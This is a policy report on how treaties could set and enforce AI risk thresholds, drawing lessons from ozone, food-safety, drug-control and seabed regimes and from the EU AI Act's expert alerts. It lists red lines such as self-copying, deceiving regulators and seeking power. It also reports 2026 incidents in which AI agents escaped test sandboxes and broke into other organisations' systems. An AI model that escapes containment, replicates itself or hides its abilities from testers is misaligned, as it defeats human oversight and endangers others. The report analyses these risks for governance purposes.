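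Developers could put their losses in the same units by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the text. They would also need common test text that no model had trained on. Ivanov used text that appeared after all his models' training data ended, and the models' ranking changed little between web pages, code and other text. Rival states would have more to disagree about when choosing the text, such as the shares of English and Chinese.

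Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures bear more directly on loss of control, but outsiders would need access inside the company to check them.

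### Red lines

Some scientists would rather name forbidden behaviours. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that proposed several red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and scientists called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. These proposals are easier to explain to a parliament than a loss of 0.89, and states may find them easier to accept because few governments want an AI system to do any of these things. But someone would still have to turn each line of the Beijing statement into a measurement:

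- Copying itself without human approval. Testers could check whether a system with internet access can install a working copy of itself on an outside computer, and how much help it needs.
- Improving itself without human approval. Inspectors would need to know how much of the research AI does on its own, and whether one manager's approval of a year-long automated project counts as approval of every step.
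- Helping people make weapons of mass destruction. This calls for trials with novices like those the Frontier Model Forum describes, and a figure for how much help is too much.
- Carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Governments would have to put a price on serious damage and decide how much human direction still leaves an attack autonomous.
- Misleading its designers or regulators about these abilities. Testers would have to compare behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use, which is hard if the system can tell the two apart.
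- Seeking undue power. There is no obvious unit for this, and governments would probably argue about "undue" for years.

Many of these lines concern what a system can do, so they are capability thresholds and have the same testing problems. A ban on what systems do avoids some of those problems but requires evidence about very rare events. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without the behaviour, it could still happen about once in every hundred uses. To show that it happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need to run about three million trials under realistic conditions without seeing it.

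Incidents in real use provide stronger evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. An agent can escape without copying itself, so two governments could agree on every detail of such an incident and still dispute whether it crossed the line. OpenAI disclosed this incident, but a company or state that concealed its own would appear to have a better record unless inspectors could read its logs.

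### Comparing the candidates

A treaty could combine these targets. A low compute threshold could select models for examination, agreed tests could determine what their developers may do with them, and a sudden fall in loss could bring the next tests forward. Testers would use red lines to decide which abilities to look for.

| Target | Can rivals measure it? | Can developers control it? | Does it track the harm? | Does it resist gaming? |
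|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Partly; large clusters are visible but exact totals are secret | Yes | Loosely, and less each year | Weakly; reasoning at the time of use escapes the count |
| Capability threshold | Only with access to the right version of the model | Partly; training can produce unexpected abilities | Closely, for the dangers the tests cover | Weakly if models recognise tests; fixed rules on versions and attempts help |
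| Perplexity limit | Only with access to the pretrained model and common test text | Yes | Partly; it misses reinforcement learning | Weakly; a developer can raise the loss at little cost |
| Red lines | Rarely, unless an incident becomes public | Partly; rare behaviour is hard to rule out | Very closely | Weakly unless definitions are precise and inspectors can read logs |

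## Turning a finding into a legal duty

An agreed target defines how much harm is too much, but a government that has clearly exceeded it may still be free to do nothing unless a rule connects the experts' finding to an obligation. Treaties on the ozone layer, food trade, drugs and the seabed contain such rules, as does the EU's AI Act. The five designs differ mostly in how much of the decision governments kept for themselves, and in all of them somebody can stop a finding from having any effect.

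### Adjusting the ozone limits

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* allows the parties to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Those are the reviews the parties must hold at least every four years. A tightening of this kind is an adjustment, and it binds every party without fresh ratification. It takes four steps:

1. The expert panels convened for a review report within a year, under the rule the Ozone Secretariat quotes.
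2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote.
4. The UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party of the decision. Six months later the new limit is law for all of them, unless they chose another date.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol "may" adjust its limits but are not required to, so even if a panel reports that a chemical is easy to replace, they can lawfully leave its schedule unchanged. Unusually, if they do vote for an adjustment, a government that loses the vote cannot opt out. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, a treaty record, quotes the rule that these decisions are "binding on all Parties", and a government can only avoid them by leaving the treaty, on a year's notice.

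The voting rule determines who can block an adjustment. It has always required two-thirds of the parties present and voting. In the 1987 version, those parties also had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few big consumers could block any adjustment. A later amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced that condition with two others: a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. If 148 developing countries and 50 others vote, 25 of those 50 can defeat a proposal even if every developing country, about three-quarters of the total, supports it. No single country can block it alone, however much of the chemical it uses. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

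The adjustments of December 1995 show how long the process takes. Meeting in Vienna, the parties cut the allowance for HCFCs, chemicals that had replaced some CFCs but still damage the ozone layer. A developed country's annual limit had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 percent of its 1989 CFC consumption. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered that percentage to 2.8. For a country that consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in 1989, the limit would have fallen from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800. The parties decided on 7 December, and the UN sent its notice about two months later. The new limits took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). This was eight months after the vote, almost the same interval as for the first adjustments, which the parties adopted in London in June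 1990 and which took effect in March 1991.

Adjustments can change the amount and timing of cuts, but they can't add a new chemical. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. States had agreed in advance to tighter limits on listed products, but they were less willing to let a majority regulate an industry that nobody had mentioned when they signed. According to an early United Nations handbook, the parties used both procedures at their 1990 and 1992 meetings. The 1990 adjustments took effect within nine months, while the amendment from the same meeting took more than two years.

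In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the final phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years, and it took effect in May 2008. They could not have used an adjustment to limit HFCs, however precisely the assessment panels described their warming effect, because HFCs were not on the protocol's list of controlled substances. Limiting them took the Kigali amendment of 2016, which entered into force in 2019 and which the United States did not ratify until 2022.

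### Food standards and the burden of proof

World trade law gives a finding a different kind of force. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) lets a government restrict imports to protect health. Other governments can challenge the restriction if they suspect that it is really meant to protect local farmers. Under Article 3.2, a restriction that conforms to international standards is "presumed to be consistent with the relevant provisions of this Agreement", so a government that copies the standard is fairly safe from challenge.

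For food, those standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which more than 180 governments agree on matters such as how much of a drug may remain in meat. Scientists on JECFA, a separate committee of the UN's food and health agencies, first estimate a safe daily intake and propose limits. A Codex committee of government delegates then negotiates the proposal, and the full commission adopts it by consensus or, failing that, by a majority of votes cast. The presumption applies only to standards the commission has adopted, so the experts' proposal has no special standing in trade law before then.

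Ractopamine, a drug farmers feed to pigs and cattle to produce leaner meat, took more than eight years to get through this process. In 2004 JECFA set a safe intake of one microgram a day for each kilogram of a person's weight. It divided 67 micrograms per kilogram, the highest dose that had shown no effect on the heart in a small human study, by a safety factor of 50 and rounded down. It then proposed a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, with higher limits for liver and kidney. A 60-kilogram adult would have to eat six kilograms of steak at that limit every day to reach the safe intake.

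The EU, which had banned growth-promoting drugs of this type, opposed the proposal. Its food safety agency pointed out in 2009 that the human study had included only six men. China also objected, partly because its consumers eat organs that JECFA's limits did not cover. JECFA reviewed Chinese data in 2010 and kept its proposal. The United States, Canada and Brazil, whose farmers used the drug, wanted a standard. Without a consensus, the commission held a secret ballot in Rome in July 2012 and adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. JECFA's advice had been essentially the same for eight years, but its legal effect depended on this vote.

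The EU did not have to lift its ban. Article 3.3 lets governments protect health more strictly than Codex does if they have a scientific justification. In a 1998 dispute over growth hormones, the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, ruled that a country complaining about a departure from a standard bears the initial burden of proof and must first make a plausible case. The presumption protects governments that follow Codex without making departures illegal.

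The EU lost that hormone case anyway, because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. It kept the ban, and from 1999 the WTO allowed the United States and Canada to impose extra tariffs on European goods, worth about $117 million a year in the American case. So a rich government could ignore the ruling if it was willing to accept the tariffs. Ractopamine caused less of a legal fight. Several large American meat companies eventually stopped using it in pigs so that they could sell to China. The size of the Chinese market mattered more to them than the Codex standard, which favoured their side.

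### Drug control: settled facts and open decisions

The UN's 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances comes closest to making an expert body's findings conclusive. It sorts drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and many sedatives into four schedules with different levels of control. When a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes adding a drug, WHO experts assess how dangerous and medically useful it is. Under Article 2(5), WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". But the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, makes the decision and may also weigh "economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors".

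The wording separates arguments about facts from arguments about practical burdens. A government can't properly dispute WHO's finding on whether a sedative is addictive, but it can vote against controlling the drug on the grounds that this would overload its customs service, and nobody checks whether that is its real reason.

A drug enters a schedule only if two-thirds of the commission's members (36 of 53) vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies the parties. During that time, a party can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, although it must still apply a minimum set. It can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council, a larger political body, to review and possibly reverse the decision.

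WHO's assessment seems to have helped in the case of ketamine. China, which had a serious problem with recreational ketamine use, proposed putting the drug under international control. WHO advised against this because ketamine is an essential anaesthetic in poor countries, where hospitals often have no good alternative, and controls could make it hard to obtain. In March 2015 the commission postponed the decision. WHO's special legal standing may have made the proposal harder to defend, but doctors and governments in countries that relied on ketamine had also lobbied strongly against it.

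The cannabis votes of 2020 show how freely governments can choose among an expert body's recommendations. WHO sent the commission a package of proposals in January 2019. Governments postponed the vote twice and held it on 2 December 2020, 22 months later.

| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 drug treaty, the list for especially dangerous drugs | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
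| Move THC, the main intoxicating compound, into the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt preparations of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound, with at most 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

Rejecting the THC proposal also ended the linked plan to remove THC from the 1971 convention. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I of the older treaty, so governments still had to limit the drug to medical and scientific use. In the one change they accepted, governments mainly dropped a recommendation for extra-strict controls and acknowledged that cannabis has medical uses.

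These votes are an imperfect test of the 1971 wording because the four proposals concerned the 1961 treaty. That treaty also relies on WHO's advice, but it has no clause making WHO's assessments determinative, and proposals need only a simple majority of votes cast to pass. The successful cannabis proposal got 27 votes, nine short of what the 1971 convention would have required. A treaty can therefore make scientific assessments determinative and still make it harder to act on them than a treaty that leaves the facts open to dispute.

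### The edge of the continental shelf

A coastal state controls the resources of the seabed for 200 nautical miles from its coast, and farther if its continental shelf extends naturally beyond that. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 sets out how to find the shelf's outer edge. Under Article 76(8), the limits that a state establishes "on the basis of" recommendations from an expert commission are "final and binding".

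The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf has 21 members, all specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography. Governments elect them for five years. Their task is narrow, because the treaty already contains the formulas. Under one of them, the shelf extends to the farthest point where the sediment is at least 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the continental slope. At a point 100 kilometres from the foot, that means one kilometre of sediment. The treaty also sets outer limits, such as 350 nautical miles from the coast, that apply however thick the sediment is.

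A state sends its survey data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, normally within ten years of joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Seven members examine the data, and the full commission adopts recommendations by a two-thirds majority. If the state disagrees, it can submit a new or revised claim. If it accepts the recommendations, it sets the outer limits of its shelf on that basis and deposits the charts with the UN.

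Australia filed its claim in November 2004, and in April 2008 the commission confirmed its rights over about 2.5 million square kilometres of seabed beyond the 200-mile line. Australia proclaimed most of those limits in 2012. Russia was the first state to file, in 2001, but the commission asked for better evidence on the Arctic. Russia filed a revised claim in 2015 and received recommendations accepting most of it in February 2023, more than 21 years after its first attempt.

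States accept the commission's findings as final partly because they want finality. An oil company is unlikely to drill in an area that another country might later claim, so a finding that secures the limit is valuable to the state it binds. The commission's findings confirm property rights, while those of the ozone panels were usually bad for some industry. The geology also stays the same, so a limit that was correct in 2012 will still be correct in 2050.

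A state can still avoid an unwelcome answer by not filing, or by filing again. The commission's rules stop it from examining an area under a land or maritime dispute unless all the states in the dispute consent. When Malaysia and Vietnam filed a joint claim in the South China Sea in 2009, China objected and the commission did not take it up. The recommendations also don't settle boundaries between neighbours. The United States, which has never joined the treaty, announced its own extended limits in 2023 without going through the commission, so the finality clause probably doesn't protect them.

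### The EU panel's alerts

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, allows a scientific panel to send the Commission a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union or meets the law's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate.

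The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, without waiting for the Commission to ask. More than half the panel must then approve it, which means 31 of the current 60 members.
2. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, with the facts and its reasons.
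3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
4. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Three panel members then advise on the measures.

An alert requires the AI Office to reach a decision but puts no duty on the company that makes the model. The company's obligations begin if the Commission then uses its enforcement powers, which it has held in full since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, gain access to a model and test it, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of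 up to €600 million.

If the Commission responds to an alert by designating a model as posing systemic risk, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This matters most for a small model with unusual abilities, which the panel could report without waiting for the Act's compute threshold to be lowered.

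The AI Office can stop the process quite easily. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing to obtain documents for the panel, but not for closing an alert. It can also ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. The panel may struggle to gather evidence, because a request for company documents needs the support of a third of its members and the AI Office's agreement. Members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so any alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid.

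The Commission originally planned a larger role for these alerts. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on them to monitor AI models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), which left the experts only two of the twelve months they were supposed to cover.

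During the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Later that autumn, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies. The requests covered every containment breach by a model, whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

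The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert. Its account of the panel's meeting in late November mentions none, although an alert could remain confidential. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. By then the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The panel has therefore influenced enforcement by helping to write the questions in a case the AI Office was already pursuing. An alert would be more useful in a case the AI Office preferred to leave alone, but nobody has publicly tested it in such a case.

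The incidents also revealed a gap in the Act's coverage. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. In a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt this. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers come under these rules only when they place a model on the EU market. If a company keeps its most dangerous model for internal use, the Commission might have no legal power to act on an alert from the panel, even a well-founded one.

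Staffing could be another limit, because a small office with a two-week deadline has a reason to close complicated alerts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a count of about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

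### Speed, escape routes and what governments gave up

The times below each come from a single case and cover different stages, so they give only a rough idea of how fast each design can work.

| Design | Speed in a real case | Escape routes | What governments gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Eight months from vote to legal duty (HCFCs, 1995–96) | Defeat the proposal, or leave the treaty | The right to refuse tighter limits on listed chemicals |
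| Codex presumption | Eight years from expert advice to standard (ractopamine) | Keep a stricter rule and justify it, or accept retaliation | The freedom to restrict food imports without scientific grounds |
| WHO's determinative assessments | 22 months from advice to vote (cannabis, under the 1961 treaty) | Vote no on social or economic grounds, or claim exceptional circumstances | The right to dispute WHO's medical findings under the 1971 convention |
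| Continental shelf limits | Over seven years from filing to limits (Australia) | File again, never file, or rely on a dispute | The right to reopen a limit set on the commission's advice |
| EU alert | Two weeks to a decision by the AI Office, under the rules | The AI Office closes the alert, or the company keeps the model off the EU market | Member states' power to enforce these rules themselves |

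Governments gave up the most in the ozone treaty, which can bind a party to a limit it voted against. They gave up much less in the drug convention than its strong wording suggests. The EU's design required the least from rival powers. American and Chinese companies that sell AI models in Europe have to follow the law, but neither of their governments agreed to accept the panel's judgment. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must also come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area. Either government could therefore reasonably regard an alert from the panel as a foreign regulator's opinion.

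For AI, most of these procedures are too slow. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of nearly seven in the 22 months that governments took to decide on cannabis, and about 4,000-fold in eight years if the trend lasted that long. An ozone-style adjustment normally needs six months' notice and another six months before it takes effect, and the requirement would fall nearly threefold in that year. That delay is still a difficulty, but negotiators could shorten both periods or base the new limit on the computing power they expect to be needed a year later.

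Finality suits AI less well. A state can safely treat the thickness of sediment as permanently settled, but a finding that a model is harmless may be wrong a few months later, when someone gives the model better tools. Conclusive findings about AI would need an expiry date. The Codex presumption could have a modest use, such as protecting countries from trade complaints when they restrict a model on an expert body's advice, but it would not make a reluctant country restrict its own developers.

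Adjustment is probably the best of the five for changing general limits, provided the treaty lists the right quantities from the start. If it listed only training compute, the parties could lower the limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to cover reinforcement learning or the compute a model uses while answering questions. A wide list is harder to negotiate, though, because each government has to accept future limits on techniques it may not yet understand.

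Adjustment is still no help when experts discover a dangerous model that is already in use. An alert suits that case much better, but it would have to do more than the EU's version does. A treaty could provide that an alert from a majority of the experts suspends a model's release for 60 days unless governments vote to lift the suspension sooner. If governments delayed, the suspension would then stay in place. The rule would be worth having even if most alerts were mistaken, so long as the danger was large enough. For example, if a suspension after a correct alert prevents 20 times the harm that each suspension causes, the rule does more good than harm whenever more than one alert in 20 is correct. But the power to impose even a short suspension would make seats on the panel far more valuable to companies and governments, which would raise all the problems of appointment and bias again.

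The ozone treaty's voting rule would also be hard to copy. It works because each group has dozens of members and none of them can block an adjustment alone. The most advanced AI models come mainly from the United States and China. If an AI treaty required a majority in each of two groups, one dominated by the United States and the other by China, each country would in effect have a veto. A treaty could reverse the rule, so that the limit tightens automatically by an amount the panel calculates unless both groups vote to stop it. The two countries might accept this more readily if they agreed to it before either knew which of them it would restrain first.

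## Creating a market for substitutes

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by consensus partly because companies kept finding other ways to chill food, make foam and clean circuit boards. A substitute is a product or method that meets the same need as the restricted one with less harm. Substitutes make it cheaper to comply with a finding, and a company that sells one may even profit from a finding it once opposed.

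Whether the substitutes or the limits came first matters a lot. Governments should fund research and wait if they can agree on limits only after substitutes exist, but waiting is a mistake if the prospect of limits produces the substitutes.

### Did DuPont already have the replacements?

According to a common account, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed limits because it had replacements ready to sell. Jehn gave a version of this account in June 2026, writing that the big producers changed their minds only after someone had found substitutes. Pielke (2012) argued in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* that innovation came before the treaty. In a longer essay, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* (Dialogue Earth), he wrote that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

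Edward Parson, writing for Legal Planet in April 2026, argues that the threat of deep cuts drove both producers and users of CFCs to develop alternatives. He calls the claim that alternatives were known and available before the key decisions "almost entirely wrong".

In September 1986, a year before governments signed the treaty, DuPont said it had published a list of compounds in 1980 that could replace CFCs in some uses but not all. It said it had not brought most of them to market because neither customers nor regulators had given it a reason to. It thought that with the right incentives it could sell alternatives in volume in about five years, the time it would need to test for toxicity, build new factories and change customers' equipment.

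Its research spending rose and fell with the threat of regulation. The figures below come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) and from Smith (1998). The two disagree about the 1970s.

| Period | DuPont's spending on substitutes | Prospect of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | About $70 million in total (Falkner), or $3–4 million a year (Smith) | The United States bans most CFC aerosols |
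| Early 1980s | Nothing | Plans for wider American limits stall |
| About 1986 | $5 million | Scientists have found the ozone hole, and treaty talks resume |
| 1988 | Over $30 million | The treaty requires a 50 per cent cut |
| 1989 | Over $45 million | Governments discuss a complete phase-out |

Even the early work on substitutes that Pielke cites followed a threat of regulation. Scientists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and American politicians were soon proposing bans. Producers gave up the work around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation.

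In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, without naming a date. Company officials said replacements for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* reports that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989 and that the first of these products went on sale in 1991. Governments had already agreed in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000.

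*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) provides broader evidence than one company's history can. It counts American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate replacements for CFCs, and compares them with those mentioning hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the replacements, and the number was flat. Afterwards patents rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. A different statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 per cent.

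Dugoua also tested whether companies had made a breakthrough and kept it secret until the treaty was signed. If they had, patenting should have jumped in 1987 and 1988. Instead, it rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Dugoua took 12 of her 14 molecules from a December 1988 industry study, so she was counting patents on chemicals that companies had already singled out after the treaty, which would exaggerate the increase. Her study also can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the alarming discoveries about the ozone layer in the same years. But patents rose about as much for molecules that never appeared in consumer goods, which suggests that worried shoppers were not the main cause.

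"Almost entirely wrong" is therefore a little strong, because chemists had known the molecules for decades, and DuPont's admission that it could sell them within about five years made a phase-out much easier to defend. But the dates support Parson on the work of turning those molecules into products.

DuPont also had a commercial motive, which fits both accounts. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain that the two main CFCs had become barely profitable, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors. Most customers could afford the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay it while CFCs were still available, so DuPont could profit from the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs.

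### A producer's choice over ten years

Suppose a company earns 10 a year from an old product and is planning for the next ten years. It could spend 20 now to develop a substitute that would earn 6 a year. Governments may ban the old product after year five. Customers prefer the old product, so they will buy the substitute only if there is a ban.

| | No ban | Ban after year five |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not invest | 100 | 50 |
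| Company invests | 80 | 60 |

The investment costs 20 and brings in 30 if the ban comes and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of a ban is *p*, the expected return is 30*p*, which exceeds the cost only when *p* is above two-thirds. A company that thinks a ban is as likely as not will therefore do no research, and it can then truthfully tell the government that it has no substitute.

A credible finding can help here. If a panel's report persuades the company that the chance of a ban is 80 per cent instead of 50, the expected return rises from 15 to 24, and the research goes ahead. But if the company expects governments to ignore the report, *p* stays the same, however good the report is.

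The date of the ban matters as much as its probability. If the ban starts after year seven, the substitute has only three years to earn money and brings in 18, so the company won't invest even if the ban is certain. If the ban starts after year three, the substitute brings in 42, and a 48 per cent chance of a ban is enough to justify investing. But a company that needs five years to develop the substitute won't have it ready by then. Governments need to set a date that gives companies time to finish their research and still earn back what they spent on it.

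The company still opposes the ban, because its best result is 60 with a ban and 100 without one. Now suppose the substitute would earn 12 a year. Before spending anything, the company expects 90 with a ban and 100 without, so it lobbies against the ban. Once it has spent the 20, it can't recover that money either way. It then expects 110 with a ban and 100 without, so it supports the ban.

DuPont behaved roughly this way. In 1991, as its own substitutes were reaching the market, its executives encouraged the American government to speed up the phase-out of CFCs, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. They cited new measurements of ozone loss over the Arctic, perhaps sincerely, but the company's interests had also changed.

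Promising a ban only if a substitute is found can discourage companies from looking for one. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush said the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available". If the company in the example were the only one able to develop a substitute, finding one would trigger the ban and cut its earnings from 100 to 60, so it would earn more by not finding one. Competition weakens this incentive, since a rival with no sales of the old product to protect may find the substitute first. The 1987 treaty avoided the problem by requiring a 50 per cent cut whether or not substitutes were available.

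### Finding alternatives use by use

The best replacement for a restricted product sometimes comes from outside the companies that produce it. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with the solvent CFC-113, and at first they called it essential. The US military, the largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents, and chemical companies warned that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than other CFCs. In 1988 AT&T and a small chemical company, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace it. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont lost some of its most profitable remaining CFC business as customers switched to soap and water or improved their soldering. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

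Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved much more slowly. They worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant, and the industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing until 1990. A panel that had asked only whether the world could replace CFCs would have had to give one unhelpful answer for both industries.

TEAP instead had separate groups ask what could replace the chemical in each application. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the engineers then went back to their industries and urged others to adopt the substitutes they had found. A report that a cut was feasible therefore helped make it feasible. Such a report also raises *p* in the example, because governments are more willing to ban a product when their own experts say that industry can manage without it.

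### Exemptions for essential uses

Some uses had no replacement when the deadline arrived. Without exemptions, the parties would have had to delay the whole phase-out or cut off people who depended on the chemical. In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/25* set two tests. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for the environment and health. The parties should allow new production for an essential use only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit the use and its emissions, and existing stocks can't supply them.

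The procedure puts the work on whoever wants to keep using the chemical:

1. A government nominates a use and a quantity. It has to explain what it is doing to find alternatives.
2. TEAP reviews the nomination and reports at least three months before the parties meet. In later reports, it also says which uses should no longer qualify.
3. The parties approve a quantity, or refuse.
4. The government divides the approved amount among companies. In the United States, according to the EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, the total could not exceed what the parties had authorised.

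Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. In 1996, when developed countries stopped using CFCs in other aerosols, many treatments still had no good CFC-free inhaler. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) put the worldwide need at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for 500 million inhalers. That was about 1 per cent of the roughly 1.03 million tonnes of CFCs the world produced in 1985, based on the figure in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Exempting inhalers let the parties go ahead with phasing out the rest.

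CFC inhalers ended in 2016, twenty years after the exemption began, according to APCTT (2016), a UN centre for technology transfer. An exemption weakens the incentive to find a replacement because the company concerned sees a lower chance of a ban, so the time limits and repeated reviews matter. Users of the fumigant methyl bromide had a more generous version of the rule and stretched it a long way.

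Aircraft may need an exemption next. Developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, but airlines still protect cargo holds from fire with halon 1301 recovered from old equipment. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that the supply will run out around 2035, give or take four years. The EU's proposed restrictions on PFAS could cover one possible replacement, and the draft opinion on them proposes no exemption for its use in cargo holds. The nomination procedure also suits aviation poorly, because aircraft and their parts constantly cross borders and no country can calculate its own annual need. The panel has suggested that the parties consider whether to change the procedure.

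### When the substitute causes harm

HCFCs and HFCs, the chemical industry's first replacements for CFCs, both warm the climate, and HCFCs still destroy some ozone. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon become unacceptable. Officials and companies in North America and Europe wanted replacements quickly, and according to Falkner, they largely ignored warnings that both families might need regulating later.

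HFCs were still an improvement, even for the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a causes as much warming as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 10,900 for CFC-12, according to ONdrugDelivery's *Navigating the Transition to Sustainable Medical Propellants*. Replacing CFC-12 with the same weight of HFC-134a therefore cut the warming by about 87 per cent. But demand for cooling kept growing, which increased the use of HFCs.

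Manufacturers could have skipped HFCs in some uses. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which barely affect the climate. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had taken 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept these refrigerators out of the United States because hydrocarbons are flammable.

Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, developed countries must cut their HFC consumption by 85 per cent from a baseline by 2036, while most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 per cent. As before, the leading American producers supported the amendment and had newer, less harmful refrigerants to sell. Inhaler makers switched from CFCs to HFCs and are now switching again. UNEP counts at least ten companies working on inhalers with propellants that cause less warming, and the first has gone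 on sale in Britain. Some of the newest refrigerants are themselves PFAS under several definitions, so a third round of replacement is possible.

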